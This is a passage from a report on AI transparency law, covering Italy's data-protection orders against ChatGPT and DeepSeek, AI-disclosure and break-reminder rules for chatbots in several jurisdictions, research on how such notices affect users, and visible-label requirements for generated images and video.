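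In a later study, *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood, Saria and colleagues (2024) asked 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, to read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, and others saw a comparison with typical images from past cases. When the advice was correct, doctors who saw the marked area were right 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for the others. When it was wrong, the two groups were right only 23.6 and 26.1 per cent of the time, respectively. Marking the area made doctors more willing to accept the advice but did not protect them when it was wrong.

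Doctors' opinions of an explanation are also an unreliable guide to whether it affects their decisions. In *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making* (Nagendran, Festor, Komorowski and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. An AI suggestion shifted their doses, but adding an explanation shifted them no further, and doctors who rated the explanations as useful were influenced no more than those who did not. A developer that relies on a satisfaction survey could therefore conclude that its explanations work when they have no effect on the doses doctors choose.

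Other designs might work better. The program could ask the doctor for her own estimate before it shows its answer, or show the strongest evidence against the diagnosis next to the evidence for it. For the 71-year-old, the second design would put the missing kidney test at the top of the screen instead of in a footnote. The only way to know whether either design is better is to test it with clinicians on cases where the program is wrong. The FDA can ask for such a study when it reviews a device, but a developer that relies on the exemption does not go through that review.

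## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

People often do not know that a company has used their writing to train a chatbot. The GDPR, the EU law behind the credit-score judgments, requires the company to tell them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied that duty to two chatbots. In March 2023 it restricted ChatGPT, and OpenAI, the American company that makes it, changed the service and restored it in Italy within a month. In January 2025 the Garante restricted DeepSeek, whose Chinese operators said the GDPR did not apply to them.

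### What companies must tell people

Article 13 of the GDPR covers data that a company collects directly from a person, such as a user's account details and chats. When the company collects the data, it must tell the person who it is, why it wants the data, which legal ground permits the use, who else will receive the data, how long it will keep them and what rights the person has. Article 14 covers data from other sources. The company must give the person much the same information within a month, along with the kinds of data it holds and where it got them. Article 12 requires all of this information to be concise, easy to find and in plain language, especially when the readers are children.

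Suppose a company scrapes a 2016 newspaper article from the web about a baker in Bologna who went bankrupt. It now has her name but no address for her, as with millions of other people. Article 14 excuses a company from informing each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public, which in practice means a notice on its website. In May 2024, a task force of EU data protection authorities accepted that the exemption could apply to scraped data, provided the company meets all its conditions.

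A website notice does little to inform the baker, who would look for it only if she already suspected that OpenAI had her data. Most people in the training data are probably in her position. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99 per cent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl.

### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry and on 30 March temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed users or others whose data it used, had no legal basis for training on personal data, and did not check users'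 ages, and that ChatGPT produced false information about people. IRIS Merlin reported that OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users and offering to cooperate.

The Garante later detailed the privacy policy's faults in the decision fining OpenAI, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The policy was available only in English, even for minors, and the sign-up page did not show a link to it before people entered their data. It listed purposes such as "to conduct research" without matching them to kinds of data, and it contained no information for non-users. OpenAI answered that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and other documents since 2016, and that a pop-up warned users that trainers might read their chats. The pop-up is a fair partial answer for users, but the publications are a poor answer for the baker, who had no reason to read them.

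The Garante and OpenAI's managers met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to Lewis Silkin (2023).

### How far each change reached

The Garante required several of the tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could have built an Italian version without changing ChatGPT elsewhere. The table lists each condition and what OpenAI did.

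| Change | Where the Garante required it | Where OpenAI applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about training, for users and non-users | On the website, with no limit | Worldwide, as a public web page |
| Form to object to training or ask for erasure | At least Italy | Europe |
| Correction of false statements about a person | At least Italy | Europe, by email or the same form, but without a guarantee |
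| Link to the privacy policy before sign-up | Italy | Home, log-in and sign-up pages, reach beyond Italy unclear |
| New legal ground for training on users' chats | No limit stated | Europe, since it is a GDPR concept |
| Way to keep one's chats out of training | At least Italy | Form for all European users, then a setting worldwide |
| Age declaration | Italy | Italy, reach beyond it unclear |
| Age verification | No limit stated | Italy only |
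| Information campaign | Italian media | Italy only |

OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal ground. This lets a company use people's data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on them, but they can object, which is why OpenAI has objection forms. Its descriptions of the form for non-users differ slightly. In April 2023 it described a tool for European users, and in May a removal tool for anyone who objected to training. Blitz Quotidiano quotes the Garante as saying the improvements reached Europeans and, "in some cases", people outside Europe.

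Correcting false statements proved harder. OpenAI said in November 2023 that it corrected errors where it could, for example by further training, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT wrongly stated that the baker had gone to prison, OpenAI might therefore block information about her instead of correcting the error. The Garante had allowed for this by accepting erasure where correction was technically impossible.

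The worldwide change most plausibly linked to Italy's order is users' control over their chats, but it is doubtful that the order caused it. OpenAI says users could opt out of training through its support channels from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and through an online form from February 2023. The form that Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists among the improvements was therefore at most a more visible version of an existing option. On 25 April, three days before the Italian relaunch, OpenAI gave all users a setting that switched off chat history and kept those chats out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of work and not from the Italian ban. She had an interest in saying so, but the order probably affected when the setting was released more than the decision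 to build it.

For its age checks, OpenAI required new users to give a date of birth, refused those under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent agreed. In September 2023 it told the Garante that it had chosen a British company, Yoti, to verify ages. Users could take a selfie from which software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a temporary 30p card payment. Yoti passed on only a session number and the result. The selfie estimates were wrong by 1.79 years on average, a large error when the cut-off is 13. OpenAI's risk assessment for the system covered only users in Italy.

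OpenAI maintained that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required age verification, and that it was complying voluntarily. This may explain why it made most of its changes across Europe and others only in Italy. The rights to information and objection are the same in all EU countries, so changing ChatGPT only in Italy would have left OpenAI exposed to similar orders in France or Spain. It confined to Italy the measures it regarded as the Garante's wishes rather than legal requirements.

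Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have adopted the notice, the opt-out and the age checks, or set up in Europe, without pressure from regulators. The claim holds for the Italian age checks and probably for the notice to non-users. It is too strong for the opt-out and for the Irish subsidiary, which OpenAI founded on 24 March 2023, six days before Italy's order.

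### A fine and its annulment

For its information campaign, OpenAI bought space in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected. In a decision made in November 2024 and published in December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the missing notices, the lack of a legal ground for training, the lack of age checks, the failure to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante, and the failed campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

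OpenAI challenged the fine in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. The court held that the Garante was no longer the right authority, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

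The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court found no legal basis for that division. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made.

Lawyers disagree about whether the case can continue. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take it over. *Establish, Then Escape* questions whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, in which case no authority can. The doubt is serious because a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, but only the EU's highest court can settle the question. The timeline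 in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

The annulment also left open the main transparency question of how much a website notice must contain to satisfy the GDPR for scraped training data. OpenAI had invoked the Article 14 exemption in its appeal, but the court did not rule on that ground.

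### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's free chatbot app reached millions of downloads within days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked its two operating companies what personal data they collected, from where, on what legal ground and whether they stored it in China. It also asked about training and web scraping, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*, and gave them 20 days to reply. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

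The Garante rejected this on 30 January because the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, and Italians had been using the service. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found breaches of Articles 12, 13 and 14, because the privacy policy was incomplete and only in English. It also objected to the missing legal grounds, the storage of data in China, the lack of an EU representative and the failure to cooperate. The Garante prohibited the companies from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Unlike the April 2023 order against OpenAI, this one listed no conditions for returning.

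According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026. It does not stop all use of DeepSeek in Italy. The order binds the two companies but not internet providers, and on the day it took effect the Garante found that people who already had accounts could still use the website. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so an Italian company can run one on its own computers without sending any data to China.

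DeepSeek told one Italian authority that it was not in the Italian market, but it made binding commitments to another. In June 2025 the competition authority opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that the chatbot can invent facts. The authority had closed the case by January 2026, after the companies behind DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings.

### DeepSeek in South Korea and elsewhere

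South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also questioned DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and on 15 February suspended new downloads at the commission's recommendation. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and that this included sending the text they typed to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the text to the affiliate, published a Korean privacy policy and let users opt out of having their chats used for training. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension.

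No European authority has reached a similar settlement with DeepSeek. In June 2025 Berlin's authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred data to China. *Establish, Then Escape* counts a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel, with no lead authority because the company has no establishment in the EU. The American order of October 2026 that Kitson (2026) describes in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek* removes DeepSeek from the government's own equipment but does not regulate what the company tells the public.

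### Why the outcomes differed

Market value explains OpenAI's return to Italy fairly well, but it cannot fully explain DeepSeek's decisions. OpenAI had begun selling subscriptions the month before the order and had paying customers in Italy, while DeepSeek lost little revenue by withdrawing a free app. Yet DeepSeek did the work needed to return to South Korea, which has a smaller economy than Italy.

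DeepSeek's lack of a representative in the EU may be a sign of its decision about Europe more than a cause of it. A company appoints a representative once it has decided to stay, and DeepSeek had no local agent in South Korea either until the commission began asking questions. Legal presence may still have mattered, since OpenAI was already setting up in Ireland, whereas the Garante would struggle to collect a fine from companies with no assets in Europe.

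Cost is the explanation that best fits the companies' different responses. OpenAI met the conditions with web pages, forms and a contract with Yoti, and the Garante did not require it to retrain a model. DeepSeek could have translated its policy just as cheaply, as it did in South Korea, but its storage of data in China would have been expensive to fix. The GDPR requires companies that send data there to show that the data get essentially the same protection as in the EU, and in May 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because it had failed to show this. South Korea's commission accepted transfers abroad once DeepSeek disclosed them and gave them a legal basis. However, the companies behind DeepSeek said in Italy that the law did not apply, and they did not mention cost.

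OpenAI also had reason to fear similar orders from other countries. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations in spring 2023, and extending the forms to all Europeans was a sensible way to avoid such orders. None of those authorities has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. DeepSeek, which faces a dozen investigations, had the same reason to comply but did not.

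Two cases cannot separate the other three explanations, because the companies differed in market value, legal presence and the cost of the change. They also responded differently, and the Garante may have offered OpenAI conditions only because OpenAI asked to talk. The South Korean case involves the same company but a different law and regulator. Public orders also do not show how many developers quietly rewrote a notice after April 2023 or decided not to launch in Italy. The Garante issued fines in later chatbot cases, including €158,000 for the company behind Character.AI, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*, but a fine alone does not show where a design changed. Archived sign-up pages and settings of the same chatbot in several countries, before and after an order, would be better evidence.

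## Telling users that a chatbot is a machine

Italy's orders concerned what chatbot companies do with people's data. A simpler transparency duty requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. One sentence on the screen can meet this duty, so developers mostly have to work out who sees it, how often, and what else must happen if the user is a child. The EU applies the duty to almost every AI system that converses with people. South Korea applies a similar one to generative AI, while California, New York and China concentrate on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

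### The EU: a notice unless the machine is obvious

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on sale by then. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, a provider can leave out the notice only if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a non-binding interpretation of these terms.

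Interaction means a two-way exchange, so the duty covers chatbots, voice assistants, humanoid robots and bots on social media, but not spam filters or translation tools. No notice is needed when a customer service employee uses AI to draft a reply, then checks and sends it, because the customer is dealing with the employee. The customer must get a notice if software sends the reply, even if an employee could have stepped in.

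AI agents must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table would state both facts at the start of the call. Providers often cannot predict whether an agent will reach a person or another machine, so the Commission expects them to build agents that identify themselves whenever they might reasonably be interacting with a person.

The Commission reads "obvious" narrowly, limiting it to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its examples include coding assistants available only to professional developers, diagnostic tools for trained health staff, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. The heart-failure program would probably need no notice in a doctor's office. Help-desk chatbots, lifelike robot pets and realistic avatars in virtual reality do need one. So does any chatbot open to the general public, because its users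 include children and others who may not recognise it as a machine. On that reading, even ChatGPT needs a notice. A court might be more lenient, since few people who open ChatGPT expect a human.

A provider can choose the form of its notice, but it is not enough to put the notice in the terms of service, call the chatbot an "assistant", state that "services on this website use AI", or add a hidden mark that only software can read. A voice system must start with a spoken statement, because a tone alone is insufficient.

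One prominent notice at the start of a session is usually enough, and the European Commission warns that people learn to ignore banners they see too often. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, services used by children, and health or financial advice, but does not specify how often. The system must also say that it is a machine when someone asks or seems confused.

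### Four other laws

The EU requires notice by default, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell adults that it is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the statute does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests giving the notice anyway. The statute covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for customer service or game characters that can discuss only the game.

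An operator that knows a user is a minor must always tell them that they are talking to AI. It must also remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. An earlier draft, summarised in a California Assembly analysis, would have required the three-hour notice for all users.

Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must tell all users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, and then at least every three hours. The opening notice is required at most once a day. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* confirms that the rule applies regardless of age.

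China's internet regulator and four other government bodies issued their rules on 10 April 2026. The rules cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Just Security reports that providers must tell every user directly that they are talking to AI, and remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

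South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires businesses to tell users in advance if a product or service is based on generative AI or on AI that the act classes as high-impact. The act sets no interval for repeating the notice.

| Law | Covers | First notice | Repeat | Rules for minors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since 2 August 2026 | AI that interacts directly with people | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Periodic in riskier settings, no set interval | Child-friendly notice | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
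| California, since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | If users would be misled, and always for known minors | Every 3 hours for known minors | Break reminders, measures against sexual content | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater, in private suits |
| New York, since 5 November 2025 | Companion chatbots | Start of interaction, at most daily | Every 3 hours for everyone | None until 1 January 2027 | Up to $15,000 a day |
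| China, since 15 July 2026 | Human-like services for emotional interaction | Every user | Break reminder after 2 hours | Minor mode, no virtual partners, parental consent under 14 | Provider liable for non-compliance |
| South Korea, since 22 January 2026 | Generative and high-impact AI | In advance | None | No separate notice | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

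The EU fines small companies up to the lower of its two limits, so a companion app with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000 there, even though the EU's maximum looks by far the largest. In New York, 30 days without notices could cost the same app $450,000. Only the attorney general can sue there, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

### Five hours with a companion

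Suppose a 16-year-old starts talking to a companion chatbot at 16:00 and carries on without a pause until 21:00. The company knows her age. Under the rules in force in December 2026, she would receive these notices:

| Where she lives | When notices are due | Number |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 16:00, then reminders at no set interval | 1, plus reminders |
| California | 16:00 and 19:00 | 2 |
| New York | 16:00 and 19:00 | 2 |
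| China | 16:00 and 18:00, and 20:00 if the reminder repeats | 2 or 3 |
| South Korea | Before she starts | 1 |

A company could avoid separate schedules by setting one two-hour timer for everyone. The user would then see notices at 16:00, 18:00 and 20:00, with no gap longer than China or either American state allows. The timer would also be a reasonable way to meet the Commission's request for periodic reminders. Users in New York and California would see only one more notice than the law requires.

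The timer works only if its text covers every law. New York requires a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. California also requires the text to state that the chatbot is artificially generated and to remind the user to take a break. The Chinese reminder is about taking a break. One text could read: "This chatbot is artificially generated and is not a human. You have been chatting for two hours, so please take a break." The company would have to translate this text and, for a voice companion, have it spoken aloud. The company also could not let users everywhere switch the reminders off, because New York's section does not include California's wording that they are required only "by default".

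SB 243 does not define when a conversation stops "continuing", so a timer that restarts whenever a user puts down their phone for ten minutes might never reach two hours. A safer timer would keep counting through short pauses.

### Where one timer is not enough

A company that shows the notices to everyone has little need to know users' ages for that purpose. If it shows reminders only to minors, as SB 243 permits, it has to know which users are minors, and a girl who gives her age as 25 won't see any. But several newer rules govern how long children can chat and how the chatbot behaves with them, so the company needs to know users' ages even if it reminds everyone.

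In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, which replaces the state's three-hour rule. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI, whose chatbot Raine had used, supported the law. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 a companion chatbot must by default end a child's session after one hour and limit the child's use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, through an account linked to the child's.

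Under those defaults, the five-hour conversation could not happen and a two-hour timer would never go off within a session. The new law still requires periodic notices during extended interactions but sets no interval, so the company would have to show one within the hour. There also seems to be a gap in the rules for minors. SB 1119 deletes the old rules, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most Californian laws passed the previous year take effect, but the new limits and notices start six months later. A company that keeps one timer for New York and California would still show notices during those months.

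New York goes further in restricting what a chatbot may say. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed in October and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is human, alive or feels human emotions. The chatbot also may not flatter minors, claim a personal relationship with them, or use personal matters they mentioned more than 12 hours earlier. A companion chatbot that told a minor it had missed her would break these rules even if a notice above the message identified it as a machine. Each violation can cost $25,000, and the three-hour notice requirement remains in force.

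The New York bill also covers far more than companions, applying to any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, with exceptions such as customer service bots that cannot discuss anything else. An operator may offer the banned features only to users it has verified as adults, and it cannot simply take their word for it. Adults who refuse the check will therefore get the children's version. SB 1119 likewise lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the children's protections.

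In China, the company would have to switch the girl to a minor mode with time limits, reminders that the chatbot isn't real, and alerts to her guardians. At 16 she would not need parental consent, but the company could not offer her a virtual boyfriend. A company can therefore use the same notice worldwide much more easily than it can offer the same companion chatbot.

### What the services display

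The large chatbot companies' own documents mostly describe one notice for all countries. Character.AI, an American service on which users talk to invented characters, announced in *Community Safety Updates* (2024) that every chat would carry a disclaimer that the AI is not a real person, and that users would get a notification after an hour on the platform. New York's law, which took effect a year later, set an interval three times as long. The announcement came in the same week as a lawsuit over a 14-year-old user's suicide, and the lawsuit explains the design better than any transparency rule does. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

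OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It did not specify how often they would appear or limit them to particular countries. In 2025 the permanent notice under ChatGPT's message box warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes but did not call it an AI, so the notice by itself would probably fall short of the Commission's guidelines. Anthropic's equivalent notice stated that Claude is AI. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2025) also requires businesses that build public chatbots on Claude to tell users at the start of each session that they are talking to an AI, wherever the businesses operate.

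DeepSeek labelled its answers as AI-generated in both its Chinese and English versions. All these notices date from before the EU and Chinese duties took effect, so they don't show how the new laws changed companies' designs. The legal differences will probably affect age checks and the features minors can use more than the wording of notices.

### Whether the notices change anything

The EU's stated aim is to help people judge how far to trust a system. New York's lawmakers also wanted to weaken users' attachment to chatbots. One of them argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that a reminder interrupts developing feelings for a chatbot. Researchers have tested disclosure's effect on trust fairly well, but hardly at all on attachment.

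Disclosure can greatly affect how people respond to a chatbot when they do not already know it is a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, some from human workers and some from a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. The drop was smaller when it disclosed this later in the call, which Article 50 does not allow. The effect is probably weaker today because people are more used to talking to AI.

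Labels also affect how much comfort people take from a message. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants saw AI-written replies attributed to either a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

Labels seem to have less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.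 A notice may therefore make a chatbot seem colder without making people more careful about its claims, which would not serve the EU's aim well. However, participants read single messages, and labels might have a different effect in a long conversation.

Companion users already know that they are talking to software, and many become attached anyway. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, although all of them knew it was an AI. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that reminding users they are talking to a machine would help much. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue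 in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that reminders could even distress isolated users who depend on a companion, though they did not test this.

The suggestion to take a break might have more effect than the statement that the chatbot is a machine. The closest evidence comes from gambling. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a pop-up message that an online casino showed after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine. Nine times as many players stopped at that point as before the casino introduced the message, but the great majority kept playing. If teenagers respond similarly, a reminder at two hours would end a few conversations, while California's one-hour limit would end all of them unless a parent had changed the setting.

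Researchers could measure how the notices affect users of companion chatbots by comparing how long people in New York and neighbouring New Jersey talked to the same chatbot before and after New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. They would need the companies' usage data, and the comparison would fail for any company that switched on the notices in every state at once.

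## Visible labels on generated images and video

China, the EU, India and South Korea require a visible label on at least some generated pictures and videos, because these have to include their own notice, whereas a chatbot can give one during a conversation. California briefly required companies to offer such a label. The rules differ mainly in who has to add the label, which determines whether labeling is built into the generator or left to the person who publishes the picture or video.

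Suppose a company offers the same image and video generator in all five places. One user asks for a photorealistic picture of her town's real mayor wading through floodwater in a square that never flooded. Another asks for a cartoon dragon for a children's book. The generator makes 1024 × 1024 pixel images and ten-second videos at 1920 × 1080 pixels.

### China: the company behind the generator

China's Labelling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 4, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, requires providers to add a visible label and to include it in any file that a user downloads, copies or exports. The duty covers content that might confuse the public. Regulators have not clearly defined that phrase, but the accompanying mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, lists text-to-image and text-to-video services as typical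 cases. A cautious provider would therefore label obviously fictional images and video as well as realistic ones.

China's mandatory labelling standard leaves little room for design. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the label must include "AI" or "artificial intelligence", plus a word for "generated" or "synthesised". On an image, the text must be clearly legible, sit at the edge or in a corner, and have a height of at least 5 per cent of the image's shortest side. In a video, the label must appear on the opening frame and last at least two seconds at normal speed. The provider may repeat it in the middle or at the end.

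The text on the mayor's picture must be 52 pixels high, because 5 per cent of 1,024 is 51.2. A label of eight Chinese characters, such as 人工智能生成合成 ("generated and synthesised by artificial intelligence"), would be about 416 pixels wide and cover 2 per cent of the picture. The shorter AI生成 ("AI-generated") would cover less than 1 per cent. The video needs text 54 pixels high, because its shortest side is 1,080 pixels whether it is horizontal or vertical.

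Since the label's size is a proportion of the picture's, the label shrinks with the picture. On a phone that shows the picture of the mayor 65 millimetres wide, the text is about 3.3 millimetres high and easy to read. In a 15-millimetre thumbnail it is under a millimetre high, and few people would notice it.

Under Article 9, a provider may give users a file without the visible label if they ask for one, after its user agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling and for how the file is used. The provider must then keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. The dragon's illustrator could get a picture without the visible label for her book, but the hidden mark in the metadata has to stay. If she posts the dragon online, she must declare that AI made it and use the platform's labelling function.

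Platforms in China must add their own notice beside the content. They must tell viewers that a picture is generated if they find the hidden mark, that it may be generated if only the uploader says so, and that they suspect it is generated if they detect other traces. A viewer could therefore see one label inside a picture and another next to it.

### The EU: whoever publishes the deepfake

In the EU, the generator's provider has to add only a hidden mark, and Article 50(4) of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the visible label. The duty covers deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a campaign group posts a realistic AI-generated picture of a mayor, it must disclose that AI made it. A generated picture of a dragon needs no label because nobody would take it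 for a real animal.

The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A resident who posts the same picture as a joke therefore has no duty under Article 50(4), even if it spreads further than the campaign group's version. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, deployers can disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in a film's credits. Deployers must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

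The EU's voluntary 2026 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, describes a label whose main element is the capital letters "AI", or the equivalent in another language where national law requires it. The code sets no minimum size, but viewers must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. In a video, the label should appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertisements, and at regular intervals where possible.

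Deployers can use a free EU icon, which has one version for generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one with only the letters. In user tests across several EU countries, icons with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear than those without one.

The code only encourages providers to build a function that lets users add such a label when they generate the picture. The company in the example would probably be wise to offer it anyway, since the campaign group has to label the picture of the mayor and may prefer a generator that does it in one click.

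### California: an option that lasted two months

From 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act required providers of large AI generators to offer users the option of a visible label on images, video and audio, according to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. If the user declined, the content did not need one.

The state removed even that requirement on 30 September, when SB 1000 became law with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers must still embed hidden marks. A California Legislature analysis describes the bill as a clean-up of the earlier act. Providers that built the option for August can keep it, and the code gives them a reason to do so in Europe.

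### India: a fixed size proposed and dropped

India's rules apply to realistic audio and visual content, so they cover the mayor but not the dragon. The October 2025 draft would have required a label covering at least 10 per cent of a picture's surface. On the mayor's picture, that would have meant a full-width band 103 pixels deep or a square corner box 324 pixels on each side. The band would have had about five times the area of the eight-character Chinese label. On the video, a full-width band would have been 108 pixels deep.

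India dropped the 10 per cent figure from its final rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the rules instead require synthetic content to be "clearly and prominently labelled". This duty applies to companies that offer tools for making such content. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic uploads. A company that fails to comply may lose its protection from liability for what users post.

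Two months later the ministry in charge again proposed a precise requirement. Under the proposal, described in ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026), the label would stay on screen for as long as the generated content runs. The proposal had apparently not become law by August, when a minister described the rules to parliament. In IANS's report of his statement, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), he mentioned clear labelling but no set duration.

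### South Korea: a logo for the whole video

South Korea's AI Basic Act separates ordinary generated content from content that is hard to tell from reality. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a provider can put a hidden mark on ordinary content, such as a picture of a dragon, as long as it tells users at least once, when they download the file, that AI made it. Content that is hard to tell from reality, such as a realistic picture of a mayor, needs a label that people can clearly recognise. On a realistic video, the label must stay on screen throughout, for example as a logo. Art and other creative work can carry a less intrusive notice.

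South Korea's labeling duty applies to companies that offer AI products or services, including foreign companies with users in the country. People who only use a generator have no such duty, even if they are professional YouTubers or film producers. In the EU, such professionals would count as deployers and would have to label a deepfake themselves.

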